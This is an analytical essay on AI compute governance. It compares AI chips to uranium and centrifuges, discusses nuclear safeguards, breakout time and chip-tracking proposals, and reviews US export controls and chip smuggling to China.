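In 2024 Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might be better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot's *Sam Altman envisions future where universal basic income* reports that he had backed an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his view that giving people money would not solve every problem or make them happy.

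Altman did not say how big a slice would be. Suppose the world divided up the two million Rubin chips that the planned Abu Dhabi campus could hold. With eight billion people, 4,000 would share each chip, and each person would get about 22 seconds a day. At 40% utilisation, a model the size of LLaMA 3-70B would produce around 250,000 tokens in that time, far more than most people could read in a day, though a larger model would produce fewer.

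He later mentioned a trillion tokens per person, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. If that were a yearly allowance from the same model, supplying it would take about 11,000 such campuses. He presumably picked a round number to illustrate the idea, but what the idea would require depends heavily on details he left out.

The right to resell makes the plan much more like cash. Someone who sold their whole slice every month would receive a monthly payment, which Altman said he did not think would be good for people. Without the right to resell, a slice would be worth little to someone with no use for it. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer cash to benefits in kind because people can spend cash on what they need most, such as overdue rent.

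The best argument for giving people compute rather than cash is that its value might rise with AI's importance. If AI took over a large part of the economy, a fixed percentage of the world's compute might keep up with growth better than a fixed cheque, which could fall far behind. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes Altman as saying that holders would own "part of the productivity". But company shares can also provide this, and they often carry votes. In July 2026 OpenAI offered the US government a stake, as Euronews reported in *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026). A slice of GPT-7's compute would give its holder no say in what OpenAI trained next, and it would be worth something only while OpenAI stayed in business and honoured it.

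By the influence test, universal basic compute clearly copies universal basic income, because it takes most of the name and the equal payment to everyone. It owes much less to any rationed resource. Commercial interest could also explain it, since a company that sells compute would benefit if governments bought some for every citizen. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) already offers researchers part of their support in this form, with grants of up to $100,000 in money and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's own models. *To get AI right, it should be a right*, an OpenAI opinion piece in Semafor, argues for a "Right to AI" and compares basic AI access to electricity.

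### Equal shares, unequal results

Unlike sugar, which is roughly as useful to one household as to another, compute is needed in very large amounts at once to train a model. On the figures for the Abu Dhabi campus, about eight million people would have to pool their slices for a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. One person could use a slice to get answers to a great many questions from a model, but even a thousand slices would not be enough to train a leading one. If people could sell their slices, the most likely buyers would be the companies that already train such models, so equal shares could end up giving those companies more compute.

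Countries with the same number of chips would also differ in how well they could use them. Switzerland has the engineers and the power supply to use 50,000 H100s, but Yemen does not. Sastry and colleagues therefore doubt that setting chips aside for poorer countries would achieve much by itself. They suggest long-term help with skills and infrastructure, and in the meantime subsidised access to existing data centres elsewhere.

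Like a stockpile, a fixed share of compute also changes in meaning over time. At Egan's rate of algorithmic progress, the chips allowed under a cap set at the start of 2025 could, by the end of 2027, train a model that would have needed about 23 times as much compute when the cap was set. Meanwhile, the largest training runs would grow 64-fold if they kept doubling every six months. A capped country would fall further behind the leaders while becoming able to build things that had worried officials when they set the cap. That might satisfy a government that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, but one worried about a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering the cap and would eventually be counting chips in universities and small companies.

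The Diffusion Rule could also have encouraged the spread of open models. It restricted exports of some advanced models' weights but exempted weights that anyone could download. Harithas points out that this gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, many of them Chinese. A country short of chips also has more reason to use a model that someone else has already trained.

Giving more people compute can make it harder to control. Sastry and colleagues want to help poorer countries obtain chips, but they acknowledge that a government with few inspectors may struggle to prevent misuse or smuggling. They also acknowledge that agreements become harder to reach as more states have large clusters. They warn that badly supervised research grants have paid for unjustifiably risky experiments in other fields, and they would apply the same oversight to subsidised compute as to other compute.

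Public programmes make dangerous projects easier to notice. Researchers who want time on NAIRR, for example, must first describe their project to a reviewer. A universal entitlement would require no application, so if people could sell their slices freely, a buyer could collect eight million of them without telling anyone what the compute was for.

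## Chips as fissile material: the analogy and the controls modelled on it

Anyone who buys enriched uranium has to tell a government what it is for, and some researchers think the same should be true of large purchases of AI chips. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), making this material is the hardest step in building a bomb, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Nonproliferation, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, therefore concentrates on the material. People who compare chips to uranium hope that governments could similarly limit advanced AI by controlling chips.

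### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Uranium leaves the mine as ore, which a mill turns into a powder called yellowcake. About one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in thousands of centrifuges. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, classifies uranium as high-enriched at 20% or above.

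Reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than these percentages suggest, and a country with a stock of it has already done most of the enrichment work. Natural uranium contains about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 4% means removing about 115 of them, and reaching 20% means removing another 20, which leaves four.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the IAEA check. Each country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then see whether the books balance:

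material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 1,020 left. If inspectors find only 1,018, two kilograms are unaccounted for, perhaps because of a measuring error, residue in the pipes or theft. Inspectors weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it at every visit. They also watch for tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

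Nuclear inspectors work with a unit called the significant quantity because a few missing grams are not enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines it as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

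The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the IAEA's figures are not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often read them that way. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. The IAEA's figure depends partly on its budget, because if it adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for that.

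Inspectors also need to arrive before a country can build a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Breakout time is the shortest time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Under the deal, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up most of its enriched uranium.

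This accounting checks what countries declare, and originally it did little to detect undeclared activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and requires countries to report on their uranium mines, which the ordinary rules leave out. Baker finds no case of a country trying to take a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards missed.

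### Uranium or centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium in an appendix. Miners and millers turn ore into yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Each step is long, difficult and expensive, and inspectors could in principle monitor it.

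A footnote then corrects this scheme. An enrichment plant processes yellowcake, whereas a chip itself does the processing, with data as the material. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

| Nuclear industry | First version of the comparison | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | AI chips | Training data |
| Centrifuge | No separate counterpart | AI chip |
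| Enrichment plant | The training process | Data centre |
| Low-enriched uranium | Model below some level of capability | The same |
| High-enriched uranium | Model above that level | The same |

Comparing chips to centrifuges instead of uranium matters in practice because governments control the two differently. The IAEA mainly keeps account of nuclear material. Governments control centrifuges mainly through export restrictions, coordinated by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries founded after India's 1974 nuclear test. Under the Iran deal, inspectors unusually counted centrifuges as well, which probably makes it the closest nuclear precedent for limiting a country's chips.

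If chips are like centrifuges, trained models are like highly enriched uranium, but nuclear accounting does not work for models. It relies on the fact that uranium removed from one container must be somewhere else. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Bomb designs can also leak, but a country that has one still needs fissile material to build the bomb.

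Chips are easier to count than uranium or plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anyone being sure that any was missing. Chips also have fewer suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

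Chips are harder to find than fissile material once they go missing. They give off no radiation, so the radiation detectors at ports would not pick up a crate of them. They also have many more harmless uses than high-enriched uranium, so strict controls would affect far more legitimate users.

### A breakout time for AI

The nuclear definition suggests one for AI: the shortest time in which a country could complete a training run of a given size with the chips it has. Rearranging the hardware formula from the first section gives it in days:

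AI breakout time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400).

Suppose a treaty banned unapproved training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a country had 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 6.84 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the breakout time would be

10²⁶ ÷ (6.84 × 10²³) ≈ 146 days.

Inspectors who came every three months would arrive at least once before the run ended. With 200,000 of these chips, the country could finish in about 15 days, so inspectors would have to come every two weeks or watch continuously. As with plutonium, halving the permitted amount would double the number of visits needed.

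An inspection is useful only if inspectors can tell how the chips have been used. A uranium sample shows its level of enrichment, and stray particles on a floor can reveal hidden work. But an H100 chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it does after answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore need records from the chips themselves, which a dishonest operator would try to falsify.

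Physicists know fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the amount keeps changing as algorithms improve. A published model can shorten breakout time further, as a stock of reactor fuel does, because a developer who starts from it skips most of the training.

### The plan to put the atom under one authority

The boldest nuclear precedent for AI is a 1946 plan that failed. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, American officials and scientists proposed that an international agency control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. They doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a government that enriched uranium for power stations and secretly diverted some of it. If the agency alone were allowed to enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to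 work out what it was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

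For AI, the same reasoning would mean an international agency that owned all the large data centres. Inspectors would then only have to find large data centres that the agency didn't own, which is much easier than working out what each one is computing. Sophia Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea of international control but acknowledges how much sovereignty countries would have to give up.

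The idea would be even harder to carry out now. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and none had a nuclear power industry to protect. Today, private companies have invested heavily in data centres that their customers depend on for ordinary work.

The plan also failed because the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites. The same problem applies to milder proposals, since the Chinese government could reasonably see any scheme that way if the countries that control the chip supply also wrote the rules. By contrast, the NPT became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

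### An inspectorate, and something for it to enforce

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA already does much of what people want from an AI inspectorate. It sends experts into sensitive sites, publishes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

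Critics of an IAEA-style body for AI object that software changes faster than an international body can respond, that companies rather than governments develop most AI, and that countries don't agree on how dangerous AI is. The IAEA also has limited power over a government that defies it. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response.

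An inspectorate also needs an agreed rule to enforce. IAEA inspectors can ask Brazil to account for its uranium because Brazil has promised not to build nuclear weapons, but no treaty commits countries to limits on advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes combining an inspectorate with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international agency would certify each country's rules for the most advanced AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

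This would give importing countries a strong reason to regulate AI and would spare the agency from inspecting every company. It would have much less influence over the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, or over China as it learns to make better chips of its own.

The NPT offered help with nuclear power to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a similar bargain. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undermining the agreement. Countries that broke the rules would lose access to chips and data centres. O'Keefe thinks this could work because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

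Sharing benefits can backfire, as the original Atoms for Peace showed. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. O'Keefe warns that a country could likewise accept chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Other benefits on his list are safer. For example, a supplier can switch off a member's subsidised access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre, though poorer countries may not value such access much.

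O'Keefe suggests that the arrangement might at first look like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. This is in tension with the example of the NPT, which was open to rivals. The Soviet Union helped to write the NPT but could not have joined COCOM by behaving well. A chip club that permanently excluded China would give it no reason to follow the club's rules. O'Keefe would admit most countries that accept the terms but leaves open whether members would have to be democracies.

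### Counting chips

Baker studied how inspectors have verified compliance with nuclear agreements and asked whether similar methods could work for AI. He considered only rules about training with large numbers of specialised chips, and assumed that the chips would have built-in features to help inspectors, such as a tamper-evident activity log.

One of his appendices describes how an international agency could track chips. Each country would report the locations and serial numbers of its advanced chips, and keep data-centre chips in declared places. At the factories, instruments on the machines could record how many chips they made, while inspectors checked what left the gates. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly each stationed 30 monitors outside the gates of the other's missile factories. The agency would also need to track old chips, since an owner might report them as melted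 down and then sell them.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip in a data centre. Baker describes a method from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which the inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If an operator has secretly removed 1% of the chips, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of the missing ones is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of noticing. This is true whether the data centre reports 100,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% are gone, the chance of noticing falls to about 26%. The method is therefore good at catching the large diversions that a big training run would require and poor at catching small ones.

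Baker cautiously concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. Almost every country has disclosed where its nuclear power facilities are, so countries might also disclose where their data centres are. By his rough estimates, inspections would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear material, or less. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to start with a modest system for AI.

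Much of the problem lies in the preparation, because somebody would have to develop chip features that let inspectors verify a training run without seeing trade secrets, that a government's engineers could not defeat, and that did not cost too much. Baker calls these "tall orders". His history also shows how heavily the IAEA has relied on spies. It investigated hidden sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off, while in Iraq it had special powers after the war. An agency for AI would probably also depend on tips, mostly from governments with their own interests in the result.

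*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most explicit proposal to treat chips as nuclear material. It states that the goal of "compute security" is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched ...". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They repeated the advice for a wider audience in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

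Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to obtain a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and buyers to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit in person, backed by tamper-evident cameras, and would confirm that owners had destroyed any chips they reported as obsolete. The main purpose is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, so they hope China would track its own chips too, much as Russia secured its uranium with American help after the Soviet Union collapsed. For rival superpowers, they instead propose a standoff in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

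One argument for the comparison is that compute determines what a model can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The first bombs suggest a looser relationship. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb produced a larger explosion from about a tenth as much plutonium. The materials differ, but the Nagasaki design was also far more efficient. Design matters in AI too, so a chip count indicates roughly what scale of training is possible but is a much weaker guide to how good the resulting model will be.

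Some of the best controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose have no nuclear counterpart. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks, and switch itself off if it had crossed a border without permission. They expect the estimate to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which would distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. A chip could also need regular permission to keep running, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved group. They liken the permission system to an iPhone that its owner can disable after a theft, which is a better guide to how it would work than the comparison with uranium.

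### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz studied how researchers use the nuclear comparison. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation" with artificial intelligence, then followed up their references. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience.

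Studies comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups. Some look at the early years of nuclear technology, including physicists' attempts to keep their research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Others deal with international security, such as arms races and deterrence. A third group considers treaties and institutions, including an IAEA for AI. The newest group draws lessons from nuclear power stations for domestic safety rules, such as who should pay after an accident and which near misses a company should report.

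Hatz finds that the comparison supplies concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory of mutual assured destruction to describe their sabotage standoff, and the failure of the Baruch Plan serves as a warning. The comparison also makes bolder policies easier to discuss, because a proposal for international control of AI sounds less eccentric once people know that the United States formally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly.

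This is a good reply to critics who reject the comparison simply because chips are not uranium, but it shows less about how good the resulting proposals are. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, so her 43 works come mostly from people who had already found the comparison worth using. Making radical ideas easier to discuss can also be a disadvantage if the ideas are bad. For example, a threat to sabotage data centres may seem more reasonable when described in the familiar language of deterrence.

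Hatz also notes that the European Union's AI Act borrowed from product safety law instead. The nuclear comparison is common in proposals about catastrophe and international security, so it is easy to overestimate its effect on the laws governments have passed.

### Where the American chip controls came from

The nuclear comparison seems to have influenced most of the proposals, which name the precedent and copy its inspections, treaties and supplier clubs. It is harder to tell whether the comparison influenced any actual policy. The obvious candidate is the American rule of 7 October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Several of the proposals would extend that rule.

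Officials gave other reasons for the rule. The law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security as saying China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses. An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second. The bureau also said advanced chips could improve data analysis, including through AI. Another legal summary, *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, lists military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the government's concerns.

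Governments use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, so a chip can help a country design a bomb. This literal connection between chips and nuclear weapons would exist even if chips had nothing in common with uranium, so the mention of weapons of mass destruction could easily mislead someone looking for the uranium comparison.

The connection between computer controls and nuclear weapons is also old. COCOM restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s American rules sorted countries into four tiers and limited the speed of the computers each could buy without a licence, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three. Ordinary machines soon caught up with the limits, and officials raised the one for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. In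 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China was using such machines in nuclear weapons work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) continues this history. It covers both advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and adds restrictions on goods meant for supercomputers. DLA Piper (2022) explains that new chips could match or exceed processing power that had once required a traditional supercomputer, so a rule that covered only whole supercomputers would have missed them.

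There is little evidence that the uranium comparison influenced the October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China. The stated reasons for the controls don't mention it, and the licences and performance limits come from existing export law. Baker, Sastry and colleagues, O'Keefe, and Hendrycks and colleagues all wrote after the controls were issued, though looser comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are older. Rivalry with China explains the controls well enough without the comparison. Three weeks before they were issued, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That goal differs from nonproliferation, which tries to keep most countries from having a dangerous technology at all, because a country can keep its lead while both sides build ever more powerful systems.

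Nuclear policy may still have had an indirect influence. American export law has long included controls to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and officials who handle chip licences work with some of the same lists and procedures. They could have drawn on experience with nuclear controls without thinking of chips as similar to uranium.

The case is less clear for bills that would require chips to report their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House version would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on covered chips. The official reasons are again about competition and smuggling. His office's announcement, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, names China and says that better security would let American companies sell to more countries. The *Chip Security Act* (2025)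 opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the Chip Security Act when the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* urged the rest of Congress to follow. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would allow a full year and require a way to verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. It would not prescribe location checks in the same terms.

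The timing here makes it possible that the uranium comparison influenced Cotton's bill. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended location checks and compared chips to uranium in March 2025, two months before he introduced it, and other researchers had been working on similar chip features for longer. Some of them had come to the idea by studying nuclear inspections, so the comparison may have helped to develop a tool that Congress later took up for other reasons. But evidence of smuggling gave lawmakers a reason to act that didn't depend on the comparison. The central mechanism, a chip that reports its own location, also did not come from nuclear accounting, since uranium cannot do this, and the idea could have come from tracking stolen laptops.

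## Tests of the fissile-material analogy

Chips don't have to resemble uranium in every respect for governments to control AI through them. The case for doing so needs only four premises:

1. Nobody can build advanced AI without a large number of advanced chips.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips.
3. Governments can find out where the chips are and who uses them.
4. The number of chips needed to build a dangerous model will stay large.

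If all four conditions hold, whoever controls the chips decides who can build advanced AI. The same argument nearly works for fissile material. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, few countries can make either, inspectors can usually account for the material countries declare, and a bomb still requires kilograms of it.

### The quarrel over North Korea

In January 2026 the Trump administration was easing its ban on selling advanced chips to China. It let NVIDIA sell the H200, a powerful older-generation chip, in return for a 25% fee on every sale, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to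 North Korea". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reported that he added that it was like bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the remark to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who called it "lunacy". Patel, who was playing devil's advocate, tried a milder version in which compute is like enriched uranium, with good and bad uses, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". Huang also told a Stanford class that a billion people have NVIDIA chips and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

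Pointing out that ordinary people own graphics cards is a good reply to Amodei, who compared chips to a finished weapon, but a poor one to Patel, because with uranium the amount matters. Many homes have a smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, but that doesn't justify selling americium by the kilogram. Likewise, we can conclude little about an order for 50,000 H100s from a teenager's graphics card.

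Both men have money at stake. Huang wants to sell chips to China. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they ran short of chips. Anthropic also needs a lot of compute, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, points out that while supply is tight, every chip sold to China is one that an American customer doesn't get. But Amodei was also criticising an investor, since NVIDIA and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Mowshowitz opposes the sales even though he owns NVIDIA shares.

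In the interview, Huang said that China already had more than enough compute to pass the threshold for the dangers that worried Patel. Patel later denied that there was any key threshold, arguing that any extra compute helps to train a better model and run more copies of it. Huang had rejected the comparison between chips and uranium, yet his argument assumed that chips, like uranium, have a critical quantity beyond which more makes little difference. Patel had proposed the comparison, but his argument depended on chips having no such quantity.

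In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise an objection close to Patel's view of compute. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas AI is useful by degrees, like engines or electricity. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but consider that idea unproven.

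If they are right, a treaty cannot keep most countries from having advanced AI the way the NPT keeps most from having nuclear weapons. Chip controls can still affect how far ahead one country is. That is a reasonable goal for a government worried about a rival, but it is less useful to someone worried about anyone having advanced AI.

### Chips are necessary for building, less so for using

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find more differences than similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. But they accept the analogy's first premise, that an advanced model requires advanced chips just as a bomb requires fissile material, and that both inputs are physical and in limited supply.

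Horowitz and Kahn object that chips are only one ingredient, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Huang went further, telling Patel that most advances in AI had come from algorithms, such as designs that activate only part of a model for each token. Patel had asked what would happen if China could train a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Huang said that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, and that China had plenty of such capacity.

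However, better algorithms make chips more productive; they don't replace them. If a new method doubles the productivity of everyone's chips, a lab with six times as many chips as its rival still has six times the effective compute. The ratio would change only if one side kept the method secret, and good ideas in this field rarely stay secret for long. Patel also pointed out that the heads of Chinese labs, including DeepSeek's founder, have said that compute is their bottleneck.

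The premise is much weaker for people who want to use a model someone else has trained. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it, and they can rent those chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the data centres behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. The United States can therefore dominate the world's chip supply without deciding whose models run on those chips.

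### No civilian grade

Nuclear inspectors benefit from a physical difference between civilian and military work. A country can run ordinary power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has agreements based on this difference with nearly 50 countries, which get reactor fuel and promise not to take the steps that lead to a bomb.

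AI has no such dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and the chips would do the same arithmetic in both cases. Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry.

Supporters of chip controls can answer that cluster size separates dangerous uses from ordinary ones, as enrichment level does for uranium. A rule that applies only to large clusters leaves phones, laptops and most universities alone. But some very large clusters only run recommendation systems, which do things like choose the next video to show a user. American officials had to exempt these systems explicitly in their November 2026 rule on renting chips.

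Klyman and Piliero also argue that a treaty between governments would not bind most AI developers directly, because companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. This is less of a problem for the analogy than it seems, because private companies also run many nuclear power stations, and their governments answer to the IAEA for the fuel. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the approach of the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

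### How long a few suppliers can stay few

Horowitz and Kahn consider the dominance of TSMC, ASML and NVIDIA temporary, because every export ban gives Chinese companies another reason to develop their own chips. They also argue that no ingredient of AI can be kept from countries the way enriched uranium can.

Every inhabited continent has uranium ore, but most countries lacked the technology to enrich it. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls slowed the spread of enrichment but did not stop a few determined governments. Chip controls could fail in the same way and still resemble nuclear policy quite closely.

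The factual dispute is about how many chips China can make. Amodei said in January that the United States was "many years ahead" in chipmaking, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its best year. He also said China had empty data centres with the power already connected, so it could make up for slower chips by using more of them. Patel replied that Huawei's 910C was a third to a half as good as an H200, and that China could not get ASML's best machines and, by some estimates, had a tenth of America's compute.

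All of these claims could be true. Two or three slow chips can replace a fast one if there is electricity to spare, but someone has to make them. Huang is well informed but hardly neutral, because if China will soon have all the chips it needs, refusing to sell it more achieves nothing.

### Chips that went missing

Evidence from the past year counts against the third premise. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about four-fifths of OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025.

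Some of their evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia counts as a Taiwanese import in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The prices are harder to explain innocently, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary office machines.

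Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 27,500 servers. With eight chips each, they would hold 220,000 chips and draw less than half a gigawatt. Anyone can check this part of the estimate, but the rest covers earlier years and other routes, and relies largely on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Licensed H200s could account for some of the expensive servers, although a legal buyer would have little reason to send them through Indonesia.

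The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly the authorities can react. American officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it of routing restricted chips to Chinese buyers. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials also inspected the company's premises. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, when it also added six other Southeast Asian companies. The listing bars them from buying advanced chips without a licence.

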